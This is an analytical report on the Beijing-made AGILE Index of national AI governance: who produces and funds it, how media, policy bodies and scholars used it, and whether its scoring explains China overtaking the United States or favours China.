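# The AGILE Index of national AI governance: how a Chinese-led ranking was received

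## Who makes the AGILE Index and what makes it Chinese-led

The AGILE Index (AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index) ranks countries by how far they have developed artificial intelligence and how they govern it. Research institutes in Beijing produce it under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has also advised the United Nations on AI. They have published it twice, in February 2024 and July 2025. It is a composite index, which combines dozens of measurements into a single score between 0 and 100. The United States ranked first and China second in 2024, and the two swapped places in 2025.

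The makers of the AGILE Index work in one of the two countries at the top of its ranking, so readers will want to know who they are and who funds them. The index has "International" in its name, but the word fits some parts of the project much better than others. "Chinese" also needs care, because it can mean anything from a scientist's employer to an arm of the government.

### The two editions

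Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) say in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* that the index uses scores to describe the state of AI governance in each country, so that governments can see what stage they have reached and what they lack. Their starting principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". On this view, too little governance lets the technology harm society and too much stifles innovation, so a country with a large AI sector needs more governance than one that has barely begun developing AI.

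Four pillars follow from the principle. Development level covers the size of a country's AI research, infrastructure and industry, with indicators such as papers, patents, data centres and private investment. Governance environment covers the conditions a government works in. Recorded AI incidents lower this score, while good government in general and progress on sustainable development raise it. Governance instruments covers what the state has put in place, such as a national strategy, a responsible body, standards, laws and participation in international agreements.

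The last pillar, governance effectiveness, measures how well the public understands and accepts AI, how far women, older people and the poor take part, how openly a country's developers share models and data, and how much its researchers publish on AI governance. Its name is a little misleading, because none of its indicators measures whether anyone enforces the rules or whether harm falls as a result.

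The first edition, published on 4 February 2024, covered 14 countries: the G7, the five original BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It had 39 indicators grouped into 18 dimensions. The second edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), expanded to 40 countries and 43 indicators but had only 17 dimensions, because research on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals went from being its own dimension to being one indicator in another. The four pillars stayed the same, but much beneath them changed, so a country's scores in the two editions do not measure quite the same thing. For example, the second edition dropped the size of a country's AI budget and the number of its regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), and made public trust in AI applications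 and research on AI safety separate indicators.

A preview of the second edition appeared on 8 July 2025. Zeng and colleagues posted the edition as a preprint two days later and revised it on 30 July. No third edition is known as of December 2026. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, a Chinese ranking with a similar name, comes from a different team, at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai.

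### What is international about it

The second edition of the AGILE Index covers 40 countries, ranging from Denmark and the United States to India, Peru and South Africa. All of them have published a national AI strategy, so the selection leaves out the countries with the least AI governance.

Most of the data are international too, and the source list includes no Chinese official statistics. Zeng and colleagues took incident counts from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and other databases, patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization, investment figures from Stanford University's AI Index, public opinion largely from the polling company Ipsos, and measures of general government quality from the World Bank and UN agencies. They counted papers in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and open models on the American platform Hugging Face.

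The one large exception to this reliance on outside sources is the governance-instruments pillar. For 12 of its 13 indicators, the stated source is "desk research", meaning that team members read public documents from all over the world and decided for themselves whether a country has, say, an AI strategy with concrete targets or a law that deals specifically with AI. The team turned to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, for a yardstick, and in the 2025 edition it matched each dimension to articles of UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

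The 2024 edition lists 17 authors, all with Chinese affiliations. Fourteen are at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in its institutes of automation and philosophy, and three are at a centre that Zeng directs. The 2025 edition lists 13, again all at institutes in China. The reports do not give the researchers' nationalities. Neither edition names a foreign institute as a partner.

The index is also funded with Chinese public money. Both editions acknowledge the same grant from the National Science and Technology Major Project of China, a central-government programme, and the 2025 edition also acknowledges the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission. Public grants pay for research of this kind in many countries, and the source of the money is not by itself evidence about the scores. If anything, though, the funding makes "Chinese-led" an understatement, because foreign institutions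 supplied much of the data and Chinese institutions did everything else.

### The four institutes

Two institutes are credited with the first edition and four with the second. They differ in standing and have ties to different levels of government.

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) holds the copyright to both editions and receives the correspondence. Zeng is its founding director. It is unclear how CLAI is registered, when it began or who funds it. CLAI contributed few of the authors, three in 2024 and two in 2025.

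The other original partner is the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng also founded and directs. It is directly tied to the state because it belongs to the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national academy and a state body. The Institute of Automation also has a place in China's AI diplomacy. It was one of eight existing institutions in the consortium that China presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems). DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, found no clear sign that the consortium was a formal government office, but noted that all its members are subject to state supervision.

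The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, opened in September 2024 and joined for the 2025 edition. Beijing Normal University, one of its partners, describes it as a "new-type research and development institution" supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. It is not a national AI safety institute, though its English abbreviation suggests one. Its core researchers come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, and it has partnerships with companies such as RealAI. Beijing-AISI lists risk monitoring, safety evaluations and safeguards among its research subjects. The university also gives it a more political task, to "amplify China's voice".

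*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggested that new municipal bodies in Beijing and Shanghai might be positioning themselves for official recognition. But DigiChina pointed out that the national consortium, the government's chosen AISI counterpart, left out Beijing-AISI, where Zeng is dean. The consortium does include the institute where he is a professor.

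The fourth name is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems that surpass human abilities under control and in harmony with human interests. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, Peking University and Beijing Normal University are co-founders, and it has more than 50 researchers. Zeng is the director, and the psychologist Liu Chao is his deputy. According to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the city first officially presented the laboratory in March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, as part of a municipal network for AI safety. Zeng had already used the laboratory's name in his signature that February.

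The number of institutions behind the index doubled between editions, but the people hardly changed. Ten of the second edition's 13 authors had worked on the first, several of them now listed under a new affiliation. Lu Enmeng, second in both author lists, went from the Institute of Automation to Beijing-AISI, and two researchers went from the academy's Institute of Philosophy to the key laboratory. Zeng heads all four institutions. They seem closer to one research group than to four institutes that reached the same view independently.

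The evidence supports calling the AGILE Index state-funded and state-affiliated, but not official. No ministry appears among the contributors to either edition. However, academic and official work are less clearly separated in China than in many countries, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* warns that research groups there will often have closer links to government than their foreign equivalents.

### Zeng Yi's programme

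Zeng is a computer scientist who works on brain-inspired AI and is one of the Chinese researchers most visible in international discussions of AI. He has served on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics and a World Health Organization group on AI in health. *Yi Zeng*, a biography from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow. In China, he sits on the national committee for the governance of "next generation" AI and on the AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee. So he advises both the Chinese government and several of the international bodies whose documents the index uses.

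He set out his view of global AI governance most clearly in a September 2024 speech, which his ethics centre published as *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024). He argued that no country can manage AI safety alone, because the technology crosses borders and no country has yet built an absolutely safe AI. Countries ahead in AI meet its risks sooner, he said, and those behind need help to build capacity. He therefore wanted a global framework "with the United Nations as the main channel", and he criticised arrangements he called "small yard and high fence", a phrase familiar from American policy on technology exports. He also praised a UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China had led.

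Much of this is close to official Chinese language, including the phrase "community with a shared future in cyberspace" that gave the event its title, but that may not explain all of it. In the same speech Zeng called for joint research on catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI, a concern he has raised in many international settings. He also works on these themes with researchers abroad, such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, a contributor to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. He was still speaking on the subject in November 2025, when he gave a lecture at Peking University on the global governance of AI "for all" (Yenching Academy, *Zeng Yi*, 2025).

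Between the two editions of AGILE the group applied its framework to safety alone. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Index for AI Safety*, scored the readiness of 40 countries and published the result on 7 February, three days before an international AI summit in Paris. They dropped the pillar for AI development and used six others:

- the governance environment, meaning cybersecurity and AI safety incidents
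- national AI safety institutions
- laws and technical frameworks
- research on AI safety
- participation in international efforts
- "existential safety preemption", or planning against AI that could threaten human survival

The United States led with 76.0 points, ahead of the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). The Netherlands, in twelfth place, scored 40.2, and the next country scored 27.9. The authors found national AI safety institutions in nine countries, including all of the top eight, so that pillar probably explains much of the ranking. Only 17 of the 40 countries had any laws or frameworks on AI safety, and most of the laws were actually about cybersecurity. The authors found no government strategy on existential risk in China or anywhere else.

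China's entry under national institutions is a "China AI Development and Safety Network", dated to September 2024. DigiChina knew of a website with that name, but the site identified no people or organisations behind it. DigiChina also reported that policy experts in Beijing were still saying that autumn that China had not announced an equivalent of an AI safety institute. An official consortium with the same Chinese name had appeared by the time the safety index came out. Crediting China with the network is therefore defensible, though the date looks too early.

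AGILE mainly adds numbers to all this, and a reason to collect them again. Zeng's case for global cooperation rests on comparative claims, for example that countries with more advanced AI suffer more incidents. The 2024 edition put scores to that claim. China, the United States and the United Kingdom scored well overall but poorly on governance environment, which Zeng and colleagues read as a sign that leading countries face heavier pressure. The country profiles are meant to help governments see where to build capacity.

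The index also treats a strong AI sector as one aim of governance, not only as something to be governed, because it scores AI development as a separate pillar. DigiChina noted that the national consortium's name also pairs development with safety, and traced this to Xi Jinping's core message of balancing development and security. The group's safety index measures governance without a development pillar.

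## How the press, policy bodies and scholars used the index

Most of those who mentioned the AGILE Index repeated its results. A few writers cited it as evidence for their own arguments, and a team at Fudan University drew on it for a new index. There is no sign that any government or international organisation has based a decision on it. Building on the index is a stronger endorsement than repeating its results, because researchers who do so have at least judged its design worth borrowing, while a newspaper can report a ranking without checking it.

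### Repeating the results

Two state-owned Chinese newspapers that publish in English covered the 2024 edition within a fortnight, with rather different emphases. Global Times, in *Chinese researchers release AI governance index, with China ranking in first echelon* (2024), put China's standing in the headline but gave most of the article to AI governance as a shared problem. It reported that rich countries were well ahead of the BRICS group in AI development and governance tools, and that the BRICS countries did slightly better on effectiveness because their publics know more about AI and trust it more. This matches the index, where rich countries led by 28 and 23 points on the first two measures and the BRICS countries led by 6.5 points on effectiveness.

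The newspaper also reported findings less favorable to China. It noted that China, the United States and the United Kingdom face more pressure in governing AI than other countries do. Zeng told the newspaper that China still had to make up for weaknesses in computing power and data infrastructure, and should learn from how other countries regulate.

Zhao (2024) wrote in the China Daily article *Index reflects nation's strength in AI governance* that China "plays a leading role" in AI development. The article reports China's second place, its score and its weakness in data centres, where it came ninth with 2.5% of the 14 countries' total. But it omits China's low score for governance environment and, oddly for an article about governance, the jump in AI incidents. It ends with Zeng's usual call for global cooperation.

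Asia News Network, an alliance of Asian newspapers, reprinted Zhao's article two days later as *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024). The reprint is faithful, and its opening summary states that the United States came first. WAM, the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates, shortened and reworded the article, crediting China Daily. The radio station Dubai Eye published WAM's version as *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, and Zawya, a business news site, ran almost the same wording under the same headline, although the index ranked China second.

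The body of the article changed as well:

| Point | Zeng and colleagues, 2024 edition | Zhao in China Daily | WAM, on Dubai Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lead over China | 72.3 to 68.5, with "slightly above 70" for the US in the summary | "slightly above 70" to 68.5 | China "surpassed only slightly" |
| AI development | China second on five of eight measures | The same | China second, without the words "five of" |
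| China's score and its income | Higher than income per head would predict, as for India | Due to "superior quality AI development"; India missing | Evidence of "superior AI development" |
| CLAI | Separate from the Institute of Automation | Ambiguous | Part of the Institute of Automation |

Each change is small, but the first three make China look better, and the last makes the index look more official. Omitting "five of" also makes WAM's version contradict itself. It puts China second on the eight measures, then in the next sentence puts it ninth for data centres, which are one of the eight. The vague figure for the United States comes from the summary by Zeng and colleagues rather than from journalists, although their own chart gives the exact score.

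WAM cut Zeng's remarks on cooperation and the explanation of the four pillars. It reported China's result but left out that of its home country, the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates was one of the 14 countries in the index and had scored 49.4, noticeably less than its wealth would predict.

Four of the five published articles on the 2024 edition carry one reporter's text in some form, so the number of articles is weak evidence of wide interest. None of the five quotes anyone outside Zeng's team on whether the ranking is any good.

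China moved into first place in the 2025 edition, which made the index more newsworthy for Chinese journalists. Yet two web searches in English and two in Chinese found no report of it in Chinese media or large international outlets, though four searches can easily miss coverage. Chinese media did cover AI rankings and Zeng that summer. On 29 July 2025, three weeks after the preview of the new edition, the state broadcaster CGTN featured him in *Different AI action plans* (2025), which opened with another Chinese index.

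The Global Artificial Intelligence Innovation Index, a separate ranking, comes from Peking University and a state institute for scientific information. It gave the United States 77.97 points and China 58.01. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows* that the gap had shrunk by about two points in a year. A year later the Fudan index got similar attention, including China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

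Both rankings were presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which draws many reporters. The second edition of AGILE came out as a preview and a preprint some weeks before the 2025 conference. That probably explains part of the lack of press coverage, though the first edition had no such launch event either and still got articles. The lack of coverage fits poorly with the suspicion that the index exists mainly to advertise China, but it is not evidence about whether the scores favor China.

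The ABBL, Luxembourg's bankers' association, lists the group's separate index of AI safety in an online library, with a summary of its six pillars and main findings. The summary ends with a chatbot's offer to condense the text "into a short web teaser", so nobody seems to have read the entry closely before posting it.

### Citing the index as evidence

Besides reporting the ranking, the Global Times article used the index in an argument with the European Union. Věra Jourová, then the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, had said on a panel at Davos that China and Europe have no "common language" on AI governance. The newspaper paraphrased Zeng as replying that this "clearly lacks common sense". To support him, it cited the index's finding that recorded AI incidents rose twelvefold in 2023, and added that one country can hardly solve such problems alone.

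The rise in incidents suggests that China and Europe face the same problem, but it is weak evidence against Jourová because they could still disagree about what counts as harm or what the state may do about it. The index contains better evidence against her. Zeng and colleagues recorded that China, France, Germany and Italy had all signed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the G20's AI principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Both sides had therefore accepted some of the same texts on AI governance, which is at least the beginning of a common language. But the three European countries belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body hosted by the OECD, and China did not.

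Signatures also cannot show whether the signatories understand the words in the same way. Zeng seemed to allow for this when he went on to mention possible conflicts in values. He proposed "interfaces" between different countries' policies and respect for each country's right to govern AI in its own way, with the United Nations at the centre. His plan is meant for countries that differ, and it is compatible with much of what Jourová said.

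In October 2025 the 2025 edition reached an international policy audience through an article on the World Economic Forum's website, *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*. The author recommends the index as a way to find gaps in AI governance and states openly that Chinese research institutions developed it. A note below the article says the views are the author's alone, so the article is not a Forum endorsement. The article is also not a very reliable guide to the index.

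The article makes minor errors when it gives the coverage as "more than 40 countries", though it is exactly 40, and describes the 43 indicators as legal, institutional and societal, which leaves out those that count papers, patents and investment. Its choice of countries is more misleading, because it presents Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea as top performers and never mentions that China came first and the United States second. Zeng and colleagues place Singapore and the United Kingdom among their "All-round Leaders", together with China and the United States. They place South Korea among the "Governance Overachievers", which have strong governance instruments but lag in AI research and overall effectiveness.

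According to the article, the three countries did well because of mechanisms such as regulatory sandboxes. This cannot be a finding of the 2025 edition, which no longer counts sandboxes. The author may have confused the index's acronym with "agile governance", a term for rules that adapt quickly to new technology. AGILE has no indicator for how quickly a country adapts its rules.

The article also puts rich countries over 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in their capacity to implement regulation, but the index has no measure under that name. The nearest is the governance-instruments pillar, where high-income countries average 58 and the others 38, a gap of 20 points. The widest gap in any pillar is 24 points, for AI development (48 to 24). In governance effectiveness, the poorer group is slightly ahead, by 46 to 43. Zeng and colleagues also charted averages for each of the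 17 dimensions, so a gap of more than 40 points in a single dimension is possible. But it would still be a gap in what countries have adopted, because the index does not measure enforcement.

The author also reports that countries which publish their AI governance data score markedly higher, and concludes that transparency drives progress. Zeng and colleagues list no such finding. If the pattern exists, the scoring method could produce it even if transparency doesn't drive progress, because the team scored governance instruments largely by reading public documents, and a country gets no credit for rules it doesn't publish.

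The article ends by promoting the Global Regulatory Innovation Platform, a project for sharing regulatory practice launched in July 2025. It compares indices like AGILE to a dashboard and the platform to a steering wheel. It does not mention the platform using AGILE scores to choose countries or projects, so this counts only as a citation of the index.

Scholars have cited the index with more care, though not often. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares policy in seven countries, including China and the United States, and in the European Union. The paper describes AGILE's coverage correctly and notes that the index reports constraints as well as scores. It uses AGILE, along with two larger indices, only to show that structured comparison across countries is feasible. It uses none of AGILE's scores, though the index had scored all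 seven countries a year earlier.

Their reasons are, in effect, a criticism of indices like AGILE. They argue that a country should not get a higher policy score for having a larger economy or technology sector, and that a high readiness ranking does not prove that a particular legal duty exists. They also want to separate binding rules from voluntary ones. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, lets the government request information and name companies that do not comply, but it sets no fines. AGILE's measure of whether a country has an AI law would not capture that difference.

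Other researchers left AGILE out of lists where it would have fitted. In the methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) name six comparable indices, from Stanford University, Tortoise Media, Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund and others. They do not include AGILE, although AGILE and the Global Index both match their measures to the same UNESCO recommendation. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI, also omits AGILE from its table of major AI readiness indices. It is unclear whether these researchers had rejected AGILE or had never heard of it.

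### Decisions and new research

A web search found no government that had used AGILE's country profiles to look for gaps in its own governance, and no use of the index by the UN, UNESCO or the OECD. Officials may consult an index without saying so in public. Given Zeng's advisory work for the UN and UNESCO, someone there probably knows of the index.

One likely reason is that two of these organisations have their own tools. The OECD has an AI index that lets governments measure their capabilities and track how far they follow its recommendation on AI. UNESCO has a readiness assessment, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe as a national process that brings together many interested groups to examine a country's laws, economy, education and technical capacity. A government that takes part in such a process helps produce the findings, whereas its AGILE score comes from a team in Beijing. For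 now, AGILE uses data and a benchmark from the OECD and UNESCO, but neither visibly uses AGILE in return.

Even in Beijing, some experts wrote as if nothing like AGILE existed, although Global Times had introduced it in 2024 as reportedly the first comprehensive quantitative index made specifically for AI governance. In November 2025, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance complained in *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* that the field lacked a common "yardstick". It called for a quantitative framework that would show, for example, whether a country has strong technology but weak regulation, or advanced governance but too little innovation. AGILE had grouped 40 countries along much the same lines four months earlier, but the institute does not name it. The paper refers at one point to "the Index", capitalized but unexplained, so the institute may have been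 planning its own.

The clearest case of new research that builds on AGILE is the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from July 2026, by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai. It named Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and AGILE 2025 as its main points of reference. It described the Stanford tool as leaning towards technical capability and hard power, and AGILE as more of a diagnostic tool for measuring the maturity of governance. It also noted that AGILE combines policy documents with research output and other data, and tracks AI incidents.

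"Governance maturity" only partly describes AGILE, since one of its four pillars measures the size of a country's AI sector. The Fudan team wrote that their framework absorbs the strengths of both indices. The framework's capability section corresponds to the earlier pillars for infrastructure and research, and its responsibility section overlaps with what earlier work covered as governance risk and maturity.

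They also argued that earlier indices approach inclusion through governance and international cooperation, and neglect aid and the cost of access to AI. They wanted a view from the Global South, so they added sections on shared benefits and sustainability.

The point about aid is fair. AGILE covers women in AI research and internet use among older and poorer people, but only within each country. Internationally, it scores whether a government joins agreements and standards work, not what it funds or gives away. The Fudan team's claim to originality on sustainability is weaker, because AGILE already scores progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and research on AI that serves them, though it has no equivalent of Fudan's clean energy measures.

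The Fudan researchers borrowed from AGILE's framework but did not check its scores. Their discussion of AGILE does not mention that it had ranked China first, while their own index ranks the United States first.

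## Why China and the United States changed places in 2025

The United States led China by 3.8 points in the first edition of the AGILE Index, but China overtook it in the second. Zeng Yi's team attributes the change mainly to American policy, particularly the repeal of one presidential order on AI. By a rough estimate based on the scoring rules, that repeal could not have lowered the American score enough to explain the change.

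### The scores and the team's explanation

Zeng and colleagues gave the 14 countries of the 2024 edition these totals:

| Tier in 2024 | Countries and scores |
|---|---|
| Above 60 | United States 72.3, China 68.5, Singapore 66.4, Canada 64.9, Germany 62.6, United Kingdom 61.4 |
| 50 to 60 | Japan 56.5, France 55.3 |
| 40 to 50 | Italy 49.4, United Arab Emirates 49.4, India 48.1, Russia 42.7 |
| Below 40 | Brazil 37.9, South Africa 34.4 |

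The 2025 edition has three tiers. China, the United States and Germany scored above 60. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates scored between 50 and 60, so the Emirates moved up a tier. Among the original 14, Singapore and Canada also changed rank noticeably, while Brazil and South Africa stayed about where they were. Scores varied most on AI development (9.2 to 94.2) and governance instruments (10.7 to 99.9).

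Zeng and colleagues write that the United States fell "primarily due to" a more lenient trend in AI legislation. Their example is the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed federal agencies to act on AI safety, security and civil rights, among other things. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. The team collected its information on laws up to March 2025, so the index took the revocation into account. They say the United States was then only drafting comprehensive legislation, which lowered its score. They describe China's policies as "more consistent and stable".

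The part about China is hard to connect to the scoring because no indicator measures stability, so a country that keeps its rules keeps its points but gains none for consistency. China has no comprehensive AI law either. Prabhakar and colleagues found none enacted by August 2026, and Zeng's team lists China among the countries drafting one. A country with a published draft gets 50 points out of 100. If both countries were at that stage in March 2025, the repeal removed an American advantage on this indicator without giving China one.

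### From raw data to a score

Most of the raw data are counts or survey results in different units, so the team first converts them to a common scale. The basic formula is:

score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average of all countries) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the countries differ. (Both reports call it the variance, but a worked example in the 2024 edition uses the standard deviation.) An average country gets 50, a country one standard deviation above the average gets 75, and the team limits scores to between 0 and 100.

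The basic formula works badly when one country is far ahead. In the worked example, the United States had 255 important machine-learning systems, China 44 and Japan 2. The formula gives the United States 100, China 54 and Japan 39, which hardly separates China from Japan. The team therefore repeats the calculation several times, setting aside the highest scorers after each round and placing the rest on a lower part of the scale. China then gets 65 and Japan 15.

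For many indicators, the team scores each country twice, once on the total and once on the total relative to population or GDP, and averages the two scores. A country that scores 5 for its number of AI papers and 3 for papers per person gets 4. This keeps large countries from winning on size alone, though the total still makes up half of the score.

Most of the legal and institutional indicators are yes-or-no questions scored 100 or 0. The indicator for comprehensive AI laws also allows a score of 50, for a published draft or for a law passed but not yet in force. South Korea got 50 because its law had passed but was not yet in force.

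When data are missing, the team multiplies the previous year's figure by the average growth across all countries. If that figure doesn't exist either, it uses the average of the country's other scores in the same dimension. For example, if a country scores 80 and 60 on two of a dimension's three indicators, the team sets the third to 70, and the dimension score is also 70. This has the same effect as leaving out the missing indicator and giving the others more weight.

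The team then averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and the four pillars into the total. It adjusts some dimension scores so that their average is 50, and reverses the AI incident score so that more incidents mean fewer points.

Every item has the same weight as the others in its group, but the groups differ greatly in size. As a result, some indicators matter far more than others:

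| Indicator in the 2025 edition | Share of the total | Points between worst and best score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents | 1/8 | 12.5 |
| Private investment in AI | 1/24 | 4.2 |
| AI impact assessment | 1/28 | 3.6 |
| AI publications | 1/48 | 2.1 |
| Public trust in AI applications | 1/80 | 1.3 |
| Comprehensive AI law | 1/84 | 1.2 |
| Share of young women who can program | 1/100 | 1.0 |

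These shares assume plain averages, but some dimensions are readjusted, so several shares are approximate. Incidents still count more than ten times as much as a comprehensive AI law because they are the only indicator in one of their pillar's two dimensions.

### What the repeal could cost

The indicator for comprehensive laws is one of three in its dimension, the dimension is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is one of four, so the indicator makes up 1/84 of the total score (1/3 × 1/7 × 1/4). A fall from 100 to 50 on this indicator lowers the United States' total by about 0.6 points, less than a sixth of the country's 2024 lead.

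A much harsher judgement of American legislation could have closed the 3.8-point gap only if China had gained points at the same time. Legislation counts for 1/28 of the total score, so a country that fell from a perfect score to zero on it would lose 3.6 points. The United States cannot have lost that much, because the team credits it with legislation on autonomous driving since 2017 or 2018.

The repeal might also have lowered the US score on other indicators. If the team had credited the country with an impact assessment mechanism because of the order, and then withdrew that credit, the score would have fallen by another 3.6 points. Together with the 0.6 points for the law itself, that would exceed the 2024 gap. But the explanation includes only one lower indicator score, and some American governance instruments did not depend on the order. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the federal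 standards agency NIST still maintains its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

The United States also declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The declaration is one of nine international documents and meetings the team used to score participation in global governance. If all nine count equally, not signing lowered the US score by about 0.2 points.

Recorded incidents could have moved the ranking much more, since a worsening of 30 points on that indicator lowers the total by almost 3.8 points. But the American share of incidents fell from 31% to 27% in 2024, the opposite of what would explain the change in ranking. American incidents rose by 80%, while incidents in all countries together rose by 104%.

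The United States may not have lost even the 0.6 points. The methodology appendix in the pre-release version of 8 July 2025 lists it as an example of a country that scores 100 because it has comprehensive AI laws in force and more in development. This contradicts the explanation earlier in the same document. The example may have been written before the repeal, and the revision of 30 July may have removed it.

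The scoring rules could support either score. They count executive orders as law and require a national measure made specifically "to govern or develop AI" in general. Executive Order 14179, which replaced Biden's policy in January 2025 with one focused on American leadership, arguably fits that description. So does the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a federal statute on AI research and coordination. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that American AI policy is spread across agencies, standards, procurement and research programmes, and that a score based on a single order would miss this.

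### Why the two editions are hard to compare

A country's score depends on which other countries are in the index, because the formula measures distance from the average. Adding 26 countries could therefore change the scores of the original 14 even if nothing changed in those 14.

In the machine-learning example, adding 26 countries with no such systems would have raised China's score from 54 to 70 on the basic formula, and from 65 to about 75 on the repeated one. The United States would have stayed at 100, the limit. The real newcomers include countries with active AI sectors, such as Israel and the Netherlands, so the actual effect was surely smaller. On measures relative to population, small rich countries may even have lowered China's score. But the same mechanism applies to papers, patents, data centres and investment. If it raised China's development pillar by 10 points, China's total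 would rise by 2.5, about four times the number of points the United States lost from its repeal.

The team also listed nine new indicators and dropped several old ones, which changed the weight of those that remained. In 2024, impact assessment shared its dimension with the number of regulatory sandboxes and counted for 1/56 of the total. Dropping the sandbox indicator doubled the weight of impact assessment to 1/28.

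Some indicators kept their names but changed meaning. In the 2024 edition, the share of AI publications that dealt with governance was 3% to 4%. In the 2025 edition, it was about 14% for 2024 and already 10.4% for 2020. Most of that increase must come from the new search method. For the 2024 edition, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "policy" and "ethics", then filtered out irrelevant papers. For the 2025 edition, it searched titles for a list of words that includes "transparency" and "privacy", which also appear in many technical papers.

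The scoring of laws also changed. In 2024 the team's list of national AI legislation included China's interim rules for generative AI and India's Information Technology Act of 2000, alongside the American order. Under the 2025 scoring rules, a law counts as comprehensive only if it deals with AI in general, and rules for generative AI fall under a separate indicator. Countries that apply the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, also get full marks. This helped Germany and the other EU members, regardless of what their own parliaments had done.

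Finally, the team changed how it estimates a country's missing indicator scores. In 2024 it based the estimates on countries with a similar rank in the same dimension. The newer method relies on the country's own past data and other scores.

Scoring the original 14 countries again with the 2024 data and the 2025 method would separate these effects, but Zeng and colleagues present no such calculation. Most plausibly, the repeal caused a small part of the change, and new data, new indicators and new countries caused the rest, in unknown proportions. The swap is therefore poor evidence that Chinese AI governance overtook American governance between the two editions.

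### Does the score reward matching governance to development?

The total score adds a country's AI development and its governance together, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in the other. The total therefore does not measure whether the two match, as the index's stated principle says they should.

Three hypothetical countries with equal scores on the other two pillars would get the same total if the first scored 90 for development and 50 for governance instruments, the second scored 50 and 90, and the third scored 70 on both. By the team's own principle, though, the first would have too little governance for its AI sector, the second would risk stifling innovation, and only the third would have the right balance.

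A country's total can also rise as the gap between the two pillars widens. If a country scores 50 on both and raises its development score to 90, its total rises by 10 points, even if it adopts no new rules. More AI tends to bring more recorded incidents, which would take back some of those points, but that deduction doesn't depend on how well the country governs AI.

The principle has more influence on the four types into which Zeng and colleagues sort the countries. They call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because AI research and use there have moved ahead of policy. That is a judgement about how well governance matches development, and a government could act on it. India and South Africa are weak in both development and governance instruments. Their governance therefore matches their development fairly well, but they rank low, and the team calls them "Foundation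 Seekers".

One simple remedy would be to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. The country with 90 and 50 would get 67, and the balanced country would keep its 70. The UN's Human Development Index, one of AGILE's data sources, has combined its parts this way since 2010.

Even then, the scores would be on different scales. Development scores measure a country against the others in the index, while scores for governance instruments mostly count how many items on a list it has adopted. A country that scores 70 on both does not necessarily have the right amount of governance for its AI sector. To measure that, the team would have to decide which rules and institutions a given level of development requires.

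## Does the ranking favour China?

The 2025 edition of AGILE places China higher than comparable rankings do, including two made in China. Several of its design choices favour China, but others lower China's score. The published material contains no indication that Zeng Yi's team falsified data.

A ranking has home-country bias when its design or data choices tend to favour the country where it is made, whether or not anyone intends it. A team can copy every figure correctly and still favour its own country by choosing measures on which that country does well, or by knowing its laws better than those of other countries.

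Favouring a country is also different from openly stating a view of good governance. The Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index, for example, rates national AI policies by democratic standards, so a reader who prefers other standards can discount the result. The Fudan team are similarly open, writing that their framework closely matches the ideas on global AI governance that China promotes.

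### The argument for bias

The case against AGILE has four steps:

1. State-funded researchers in Beijing make the index.
2. Its design leaves many choices to them.
3. Those choices raise China's score.
4. So China's first place reflects where the index is made.

This argument comes from the index's published method, not from a named critic. Its first step is true, and its second is true of every composite index. The third is harder to establish, because some of the choices favour China and others work against it. Even if the third step is true, the conclusion follows only if the choices added more points to China's score than the size of its lead, and if a team with no stake in the result would probably have chosen differently.

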